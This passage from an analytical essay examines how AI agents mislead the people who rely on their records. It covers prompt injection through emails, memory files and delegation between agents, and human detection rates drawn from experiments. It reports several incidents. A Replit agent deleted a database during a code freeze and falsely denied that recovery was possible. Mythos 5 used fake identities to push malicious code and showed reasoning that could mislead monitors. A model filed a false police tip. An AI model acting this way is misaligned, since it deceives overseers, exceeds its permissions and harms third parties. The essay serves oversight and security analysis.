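The public record on what Google fixed is also incomplete. Similar attacks had surfaced in 2024 and Google had published defences against them, yet Figueroa found that this one still worked in July 2025. Google told Kovacs, in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*, that it had seen no evidence of anyone using the method in attacks. It said it had deployed strong defences and was continuing to strengthen them, but did not say that it had fixed this particular flaw. Startup Daily reported that Google planned to add more protections. Both products may have changed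 since these demonstrations, so the results don't establish how they behave now.

Both demonstrations depended on an outsider, but an agent can also misreport its own work when nobody is attacking it. The payables assistant might write that it has compared an invoice with the supplier database when the lookup failed, and the clerk would then skip the comparison because she thinks it has been done. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks working with and trying to break a small group of agents that had email, file storage and the ability to run commands. In several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted it. For example, agents reported deleting confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible. The study is good evidence that such reports occur, but it is a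 poor guide to how often, because it was exploratory and many of the participants were deliberately looking for failures.

### Passing the task to an agent that can write

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, each with its own tools. A main agent receives the request and gives parts of it to the others. Even if the main agent has read-only access, it may be able to get a record changed by asking another agent to do it.

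Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with invoices, in a constructed example:

1. A user authorises a main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains text from an untrusted source.
3. The text asks for something other than a summary, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
4. The main agent passes this request to a finance agent, but does not pass on the restriction to reading.
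5. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request.
6. The system at the end of the chain can confirm who is calling it. It cannot tell that the request began with text in an email, or that the user only asked for a summary.

The restriction disappears at the fourth step. An agent that hands over a task usually condenses it and may leave out limits that were obvious to the user. Someone who asks for a summary of some invoices assumes that nothing will change. But the finance agent receives only a request, from an agent it normally works with, to do something with a supplier.

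In this example the finance agent is allowed to make the payment itself, so this would be direct permission abuse, with no person involved. Suppose instead that in the payables office the finance agent can edit supplier records, but only the clerk can pay. The assistant reads a thief's invoice and asks the finance agent to update the supplier's bank details to match. The clerk then compares the invoice with the database, a check that should catch the fraud. The numbers match because the finance agent has already changed the record, so she pays.

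A reviewer who checked the assistant's permissions would correctly find that it can only read. In Miller's terms, the assistant lacks permission to write to the supplier database but has authority over it, through an agent that acts on its requests. To discover that authority, the reviewer would also have to check which agents accept requests from the assistant and what they do with them.

### False approvals in an agent's memory

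A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so an agent can remember last week's work only if the surrounding software saves notes and later puts them back into the model's context. OpenClaw, the open-source program for personal AI agents that Shapira and colleagues used, keeps a long-term memory file and a daily log. Before it shortens a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important. The agent can edit these files and the ones that contain its own operating instructions. So an agent that can't write to any company record may still be able to write to its own memory, which a company could overlook if it lists only its business systems.

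A false approval could arise in the payables office if the assistant's note leaves out a condition. Suppose the assistant asks the clerk's manager whether the company may use a supplier's new account, and the manager says yes, once someone has phoned the supplier. The conversation grows long, the software shortens it, and the assistant saves a note that reads "manager approved new account". Nobody phones the supplier. Three weeks later an invoice arrives with the new account number, and the clerk asks the assistant about it. The assistant answers that the manager has approved the account, and the clerk pays.

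The manager never gave the approval recorded in the note. Yet the assistant's answer matches its memory exactly, so it would pass a test of whether it reports its sources accurately. The assistant made the error three weeks earlier, when it turned a conditional answer into an unconditional one, and someone would need the original conversation to find it. The same problem can occur in a task history that several agents share. If one agent marks the approval step as complete, the next may prepare the payment for the clerk without asking whether anyone approved it.

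A real approval can also mislead people if it is out of date. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorisation decay" for permission that was valid when given but has since become stale or too broad, perhaps because the task has finished or the instructions have changed. They also warn that when agents ask for approval too often, people get tired of the requests and choose a general "remember my approval" option. The manager might approve one payment to a temporary account in March, and the assistant's memory might record this as approval for every later payment.

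*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily outsiders can put harmful content into an agent's saved files and what happens afterwards. In 150 test cases, the files started clean and the agent came across malicious content, for instance in an email or web page, during an ordinary task. These cases tested whether the content would get into the files. Another 150 cases started with malicious content already in the files and tested whether it would lead the agent to take a harmful action during a later task.

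On average across four models, malicious content got into OpenClaw's files in 66% of the first group of cases and led to the harmful action in 69% of the second. SeClaw, an agent program designed for security, did much better, with 13% and 11%. But it completed only 53% of the ordinary tasks in the clean-file tests, compared with OpenClaw's 79%.

These rates are higher than a typical attack would achieve, because the researchers kept only cases that had already worked in a trial run. When they generated 1,500 cases with an automated system, about 20% of those that tried to alter clean files qualified, compared with 46% of those that began with altered files. The tests also used models that are no longer the newest, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planted content was meant to make an agent do something harmful itself, whereas a false approval only has to make it give a wrong answer.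 The results are therefore indirect evidence about false approvals, but they do show that agents often save what they should not and act on it later. A false approval may be harder to screen out than the content in these tests, because it reads like an ordinary business note and contains no command.

### False reports and deleted data in the Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app by describing what he wanted to an AI agent from the company Replit, which wrote the code. The agent gave him false information both before and after it deleted his database, which is what the incident is best known for.

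The deletion was direct permission abuse. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. At the time, Replit used the same database for development and live data, so the agent could delete the data with the access it needed to build the app, without misleading anyone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

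The evidence that the agent gave false information depends more on Lemkin's own account. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he posted on 17 July that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and misreporting a unit test, which is a small automatic check that one part of a program works. A report reproduced by the AI Incident Database adds that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Someone building an app would take a database full of users and a passed test as evidence that the app works.

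After the deletion, the agent falsely wrote that the data could not be restored. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that returned an app to an earlier state, including its database. Lemkin eventually recovered the data, but SaaStr writes that the agent's claim nearly prevented the recovery. He later told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he had since learned, he would not have relied on the agent's report and "would have challenged that". His statement is the clearest evidence in the case that a person acted on an agent's false account. The evidence that he relied on the false test results is weaker, since the published accounts describe his anger at discovering them but no particular decision he had based on them.

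The case does not pass the four-part test for indirect escalation, because nothing suggests that Lemkin used a permission the agent lacked. The false report about the rollback nearly led him to give up, but that is a different kind of loss. A slightly different case would have met all four conditions, one in which only Lemkin could release the app to customers and he released it because of an invented test result.

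Much of the coverage treated the false reports as deliberate lies, partly because the agent seemed to confess, writing for example that it had panicked. These messages are weak evidence of what happened inside the system. They came from the same agent that had just produced false reports, and a language model asked to explain itself can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. Masad's simpler explanation was that the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. This could account for the false claim about the rollback, but it does not explain the invented data or test results.

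Replit's changes followed the same division. The company separated development databases from live ones, which addresses the deletion. It improved the restore feature and gave the agent access to the documentation, which should make false claims about recovery less likely. It also began work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. None of these changes would stop an agent from reporting that a failed test had passed.

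### What survives for comparison

To detect a false record or summary, someone usually needs an unaltered original to compare it with. Whether one exists depends on the route and, for some routes, also on whether the company kept earlier versions.

| Route | What changes | Permission used | Does the original survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only in name | The system of record, such as the supplier's bank details | The agent's own write permission, which its task did not require | Only if the system keeps earlier versions |
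| Notes, tickets and drafts | Text beside the record that people treat as evidence | The agent's permission to write in that field | Yes, until someone copies the false note into the record. A note about a phone call may have no original to check |
| False summary or report | Only what the person reads | Read access, plus the ability to answer | Yes, but the person has to open it |
| Task passed to another agent | Any record the other agent can edit | The other agent's write permission | Only if the system keeps earlier versions |
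| False entry in memory | The agent's saved notes, and later its answers | The agent's permission to write to its own memory | The company's records do. The conversation behind the note survives only if the software kept it |

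## Why people act on altered records, and how often they catch them

The supplier's correct account number may still be in the database or in an email from March, but it protects the company only if somebody looks at it. In the payables office, that would have to be the clerk, who usually has good reasons not to look.

### Why relying on a record is usually reasonable

Companies keep shared records so that one employee can establish a fact and others can use it. For example, someone in purchasing enters a supplier's details, and a clerk uses them to make payments. If the clerk rang the supplier to check every price, address and account number, she would be redoing her colleagues' work. In *Accountable partial understanding*, an essay on the security of AI agents, Dykstra (2026) points out that "no one inspects a coworker's neurons" and that organisations have always left part of their understanding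 to colleagues, contractors and vendors.

Checking also takes time, so it is worthwhile only if records are wrong often enough or mistakes are serious enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, gives an example in which a reviewer can look up each of nine lines in a financial statement at three minutes a line, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every line takes 27 minutes. If a share *q* of drafts contains an error, a full check prevents an average loss of 600*q* minutes, so it saves time overall only when *q* is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

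By the same sum, the clerk should check some fields and not others. Suppose a phone call to a supplier costs £10 of her time and always reveals whether a remark is true. If a false remark about a delivery date costs the company £50, the call is worth making only when more than one such remark in five is false. If a false remark about a bank account costs £38,400, the call is worth making when more than one in 3,840 is false. She can sensibly trust most of what is on her screen, but she should not trust a remark about a changed account without calling, even if the assistant that wrote it is nearly always right.

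She also has to be able to make that distinction. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly from Germany's federal information security agency, draws on earlier research to list four things a person needs in order to oversee an AI system: knowledge of the system and the effects of intervening, power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the right motives. The clerk can refuse to pay and wants to pay the right people. But she lacks knowledge, because nothing on the screen shows her that the remark has no basis, and a long afternoon of invoices may also weaken her control over how carefully she reads.

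### What makes reliance fail

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes comments from people who worked with agents in an experiment, and these show how the bias develops. One participant "only checked the first few things" and trusted the agent once those had matched. A teacher who had believed that AI output needed checking two or three times decided after some good results that it didn't. Past accuracy is a fair guide as long as conditions stay the same, but it is little help in judging an assistant's output after a thief has sent it a forged invoice.

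People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. False remarks in a well-run office would be much rarer than that. The clerk therefore gets less practice at finding the assistant's mistakes as the assistant improves.

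Frequent requests for approval cause a different problem, approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to get on with the work, not growing trust. If the clerk has approved 500 invoices in a row, a manager can't tell from the approvals whether she was satisfied with the remarks or had stopped reading them.

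Some people let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm. But they do suggest that a company should find out how people respond to prompts before counting them as a safeguard.

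The content of the prompt also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that a bare question such as "Allow this action?" leaves the user "essentially guessing". The clerk has more information than that, but her screen mixes text from the assistant with data from the company's records. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), a participant using an agent to order food read the agent's log and believed it when it listed three items as added to the basket. The basket held only two, which the participant could have seen by opening it in the browser.

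### OWASP's category for misplaced trust

Security specialists have begun to list this problem among the main risks of agents. OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, and the ninth entry is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09). In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe it as confident, polished explanations that mislead operators into approving harmful actions.

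*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, gives an example very close to that of the payables office. A false entry in an assistant's memory influences how it checks a supplier payment against policy requirements. The assistant tells a finance operator that it has verified the requirements and that the payment is therefore safe, and the operator approves the fraudulent payment.

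Summaries of ASI09 often add that the person performs the last step while the agent's part goes unseen. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* says the human performs "the final, audited action" and describes the agent's role as "invisible to forensics". SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM* uses almost the same wording and cites OWASP. Both are commercial pages, and PointGuard sells audit tools for agents. Neither the launch post nor Sotiropoulos's description of ASI09 contains the claim, so it is safer to attribute it to the vendors.

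The first half of the claim fits the payables loss, but "invisible" is too strong as a general rule, because an edit history of the remarks field would show the assistant's role.

ASI09 may also be narrower than indirect escalation. Sotiropoulos's short definition begins with attackers who exploit a user's trust, so it may not cover an assistant that mistakenly confuses two suppliers. The launch post names a known exploit or incident for six of the ten categories, but none for ASI09. The entry shows that many specialists take the risk seriously, but measuring it requires experiments on people.

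### How often people catch an agent's errors in experiments

People sometimes catch an agent, as a software maintainer did in 2026 by refusing malicious code, but single incidents can't show how often this happens. Several experiments from 2026 measured rates, although none tested clerks reading false remarks in their own offices.

Li and colleagues came closest to studying the problem of false information. They recruited 303 people online, and each person did three of nine tasks with agents the researchers had compromised. In one task, the participant chose a job candidate with the help of an agent that had read a hidden note in a CV. In another, the agent inflated one travel company's price to favour a competitor. Some participants saw a single disclaimer at the start, others saw a reminder beside every answer, and a third group got an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output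 was suspicious.

Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. According to their main table, people noticed something in 8.6% of cases with the disclaimer, 20% with the reminders and 25% with the alerts. Fewer could say what had gone wrong, 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alerts.

The alerts helped most where checking was easy. They raised the rate of noticing from 6.3% to 40% in a cover-letter task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task. An alert beside a new account number would probably help the clerk more if she could confirm the number in a few seconds. The alerts also led some people who missed the problem to trust the agent more. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

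For these rates, the researchers counted everyone who reported noticing something or answered "unsure", but someone may feel a doubt and still follow the agent. The paper also gives two sets of group sizes, 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the low overall rate. An office could copy the alerts only if it already had software that recognised suspicious remarks.

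Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people approved many bad actions even when the information they saw was accurate. In the preregistered study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, and the screen described each one truthfully. People who reviewed each action individually approved 40.3% of the seven.

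That figure overstates the carelessness a little. Nearly nine in ten of these participants let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the rate falls to about 32%. Participants also had nothing at stake in the simulation, and people might take more care with their own bank records.

Yan also found that asking for approval less often, the usual remedy for approval fatigue, did not make people more careful with the remaining prompts. A second group set rules in advance and then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18. They mostly chose rules that required the agent to ask, and when it asked about one of the seven actions, they approved it 66.8% of the time. The comparison between the groups isn't clean, because Yan extended recruitment for the second group alone and its members saw only the actions that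 their own rules required the agent to ask about.

Better information did help in an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from supplier invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

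The researchers gave each of four groups more help than the last:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
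| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of reorganising them is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer bad approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The extra 17 seconds per invoice seems manageable, since it adds 17 minutes a day for a clerk who handles 60 invoices.

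However, her error rate would probably be higher than 24.2%. Half of the requests in the experiment were bad, and people find more errors when errors are common (the prevalence effect). The analysis was also exploratory, with only 20 people in each group. More importantly, the reviewers got their facts from a recorder that logged the agent's actions, not from the agent's own description. Such a recorder could show the clerk which email the assistant had read, but not whether anybody had phoned the supplier.

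A smaller experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that the source of the facts matters as much as their layout. Twelve employees of a technology firm judged whether an agent's answers were correct, and half were not. They used both an existing display of the agent's steps and a new one that linked each of the task's requirements to the evidence. Accuracy was only slightly higher with the new display, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the existing display. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the new display showed a green tick beside it. The result is tentative because there were so few participants, but a payment screen could create the same risk by turning an assistant's unsupported remark into a tick marked "account confirmed".

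People who notice an error do not always act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to verify an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, even when they had recognised that the AI's rating was wrong.

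### A simple model of checking

A short formula shows what these rates mean for an organisation that checks only some of its records. Let *v* be the share of records that someone checks, and *d* the probability that a check catches a false one. A person stops a false record only if they check it and the check works, which has probability *vd*. The chance that somebody acts on the false record is therefore:

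P(acted on) = 1 − *vd*

If the company checks one record in five (*v* = 0.2) and a check catches a false record 90% of the time (*d* = 0.9), the chance that a false record goes uncaught is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. If it checks every record (*v* = 1), the chance falls to 0.10.

For simplicity, the formula assumes that false records are as likely as true ones to be checked, that *d* is the same for every record, and that people act on every record except those a check has shown to be false. It also leaves out the harm from false alarms, which would delay payments to honest suppliers.

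A value of 0.9 for *d* is optimistic compared with the experimental results. The table uses the rates at which people in the experiments rejected bad requests or caught planted errors. These people reviewed every item they were given, so the rates are rough estimates of *d* alone.

| Source of *d* | *d* | Chance of acting on a false record, *v* = 0.2 | Chance, *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
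| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| *EduPanel*, planted errors | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

Participants in the experiment by Li and colleagues could choose whether to check, so the rates at which they noticed problems are closer to *vd* as a whole. If people always stop when they notice a problem, these rates imply a chance of between 0.75 and 0.91 that a person acts on an altered record.

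When a company checks only a fifth of its records, the quality of the checks makes little difference to the chance that an altered record goes unnoticed. Even perfect checks would leave that chance at 0.80, because nobody looks at the other four-fifths. Quality matters much more when the company checks every record.

The least realistic assumption is that false records are as likely to be checked as others, since they may be checked more often or less. If the clerk phones the supplier about every new account number and ignores everything else, she checks few records overall but nearly all the dangerous ones, so *v* is close to 1 for a false account number. This is a reason to focus checks on particular changes, for instance through call-backs or a second approver. A false remark can also lower *v*. The clerk might normally query a new account number, but not if she reads beside it that the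 supplier has already confirmed it. If she therefore checked only one in twenty false remarks, the chance would rise from 0.82 to 0.955.

### Is this ordinary human error?

A sceptic could reply that this problem is not new. A human assistant, through carelessness or for a bribe, could also falsely write that the supplier had confirmed the account, and the clerk would pay in the same way. Companies have long lost money to false paperwork and have developed controls for it. On this view, agents need the same controls and no separate theory.

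Much of this is right, and a call to the supplier would expose a false remark by a human or an AI assistant. Dykstra accepts that delegating to people has long had problems, including dishonest insiders, but argues that software lacks some of the protections that come with people. A colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and disciplined afterwards. Outsiders have to deceive a person to manipulate that colleague, but they can influence an agent through any document it reads. People also tend to show when they are unsure. A junior colleague who could not reach the supplier would probably write that down, while an AI system's text reads much the same whether or not it is well founded.

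An agent can also repeat a mistake across many records before anyone sees the first one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a flaw in code written by the agent of Lovable, a company whose product builds applications. The agent reversed the logic of an access check, so the check blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

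Ordinary software can repeat errors too. A wrong formula in a payroll spreadsheet can underpay every employee, but such errors usually follow a visible pattern. An assistant that misreads supplier emails can write a different, plausible remark on each invoice, so the remarks would not look like one repeated fault.

A large number of false remarks can also help the checker. With *v* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.9, the clerk has an 18% chance of stopping each one. If 20 reach her, she has a 1 − 0.82²⁰, or about 98%, chance of catching at least one, and that discovery could lead her to re-examine the rest. If they arrive one after another, she would on average act on four or five before catching one.

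That calculation holds only if the checks succeed or fail independently, which they may not if the assistant also supplies the evidence she uses. Suppose it has added to a supplier's file an email from a company with a similar name, and it shows her that email whenever she asks why the new account is safe. She could read the email carefully for each of the supplier's 20 invoices and still approve them all.

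## Two incidents from 2026 in which agents gave people false information

The payables office is hypothetical, and the people in the experiments had agreed to take part. In July 2026, two AI agents gave false information to the maintainer of a public software project and the Philadelphia police, neither of whom had agreed to be in a study. Neither acted on the information, so both incidents were near misses, but they came about in very different ways.

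### False identities in a public software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing two cyber ranges that month, which are simulated computer networks in which an agent has to hack its way to a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

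In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Outsiders can propose changes, but only a maintainer can merge them into the shared code. The agent submitted its change, then created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

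This incident meets three of the four conditions for indirect escalation. The agent could not merge the code, the maintainer could, and the people who seemed to support the change did not exist. The third condition is not met because the maintainer never merged the code, so this was an attempt.

The deception was also plainly aimed at influencing someone, because an agent does not create several false identities by mistake. The payables assistant, by comparison, could write its false remark by confusing two suppliers. AISI says that nobody instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and attributes the deception to the agent's persistence with a difficult task.

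The maintainer had a better chance than the clerk of noticing something wrong. The malicious code was in the proposal itself, where a careful reader could find it, whereas nothing on the clerk's screen shows whether anyone phoned the supplier. The proposal also came from strangers, while the remark the clerk reads comes from a tool her employer installed. The refusal is therefore encouraging about code review but is little evidence about offices like hers. Even for code review, AISI does not find it very reassuring, writing that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

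### How unusual the test conditions were

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters meant to stop people using a model for hacking. Neither model is sold in that configuration. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to wrongly conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but it found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

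AISI concludes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Some of the conditions also occur in ordinary office work, though. Many office agents can reach the internet, and some office tasks cannot be finished within the rules, such as an invoice that stays open because nobody can reach the supplier. Leaving the cyber classifier on might make little difference in the payables office, because it is designed to detect hacking and a false remark on an invoice involves none.

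### What the replays found

On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up on whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the follow-up, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

There was some reason to think so. During the incident, the agent had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". When the conversation grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary that also described real people as simulated, and the agent continued working from that summary. The manager's conditional approval became unconditional in the payables assistant's memory in much the same way.

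For the replays, the researchers rewrote the summary in neutral terms and restarted the task from the point just before the agent submitted its malicious change. They added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. A simulator made up the result of each action, so the replays had no effect outside the laboratory. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

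With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared an attack. The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling the agent not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

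Järviniemi and colleagues understandably emphasise those three runs, but the explicit prohibition did stop the attack in the other 22. Giving the agent sixteen facts from which it could have worked out the rule had not stopped it in any run. This suggests that companies should write the rule down instead of expecting an agent to infer it. Interviewing an agent also seems a poor way to vet it, because if a manager had asked Mythos 5 whether it was acceptable to deceive the maintainer, it would often have said no and then done it anyway.

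Other models showed the same gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven in this comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

The researchers call Mythos 5's behaviour a form of "motivated reasoning", meaning that it based its conclusions on what would let it finish the task, not on the evidence. They identified 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, which is true of many real programmers. Another was the circular argument that the exercise must have a solution and the attack was the only route left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. They found no clearly bad arguments for thinking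 the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used the bad arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is not a good explanation.

Mythos 5 was right that the replays were simulated, and simulated people are arguably reasonable to expect in a hacking exercise. UK AISI had also described the evidence on what the agent understood during the original incident as mixed. But this does not explain why the model gave one answer when questioned and acted on another when working. The cause remains uncertain, partly because the researchers did not have details of how Anthropic trained the model.

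The consequence is the same either way for anyone relying on an agent's records. Some companies check agents with software that reads their written reasoning, which is also an agent's account of what it is doing. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded after a separate incident that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A payables assistant that wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the supplier had confirmed the account could mislead such a monitor as well as the clerk.

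### Whether newer models behave better

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the incident was a one-off. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at the task, and the researchers checked whether the agent would target an outsider, such as the maintainer of public software. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

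| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
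| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. GPT-5.5 never delivered anything, mostly because it found no workable way to do so, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might deliver something. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because it ran out of room to work in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs its output stated, correctly, that the results it was getting were made up.

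Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better. Their training may have improved, but they may also have recognised the exercise as a test of their behaviour. Their reasoning mentioned being tested much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently credit the training. This matters to employers because an agent that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave differently in ordinary work.

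Anthropic published its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's. It confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the review calls the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement since.

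The size of the improvement also varies with the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* cites another Anthropic assessment, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor. In AISI's 100 exercises, the figure for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3%. The two tests counted different things, so the figures do not conflict, but neither is a general rate of misbehavior for Mythos 5.1.

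### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The other incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a less powerful model that Anthropic sells to businesses, and was not part of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists it among cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The report does not name the organisations involved, but the Philadelphia Police Department identified itself.

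Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in the public tip form on a police page about an unsolved killing. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page.

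The model had not seen anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic pointing out that the page contained no description for anyone to match.

The police say that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached homicide investigators. They have not explained why it was flagged, and the reason may have had nothing to do with the tip being false. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), drawing on a local television station, reports instead that the tip entered police records and only the email announcing it went to spam. If that is right, an officer searching the records later could have found a false witness statement that was not marked as false.

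Anthropic discovered the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". AISI caught its incident within about three days of the first unsanctioned action because its security team noticed unusual network traffic. Submitting a web form doesn't create unusual traffic, so someone has to read what the agent wrote and know that it is untrue.

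The tip clearly meets the fourth condition of the four-part test because the information was false. An agent cannot question a suspect or search a house, but the police can, so the tip would have met the first two conditions if detectives had done either in response. They did neither, so the third condition fails and there was no indirect escalation.

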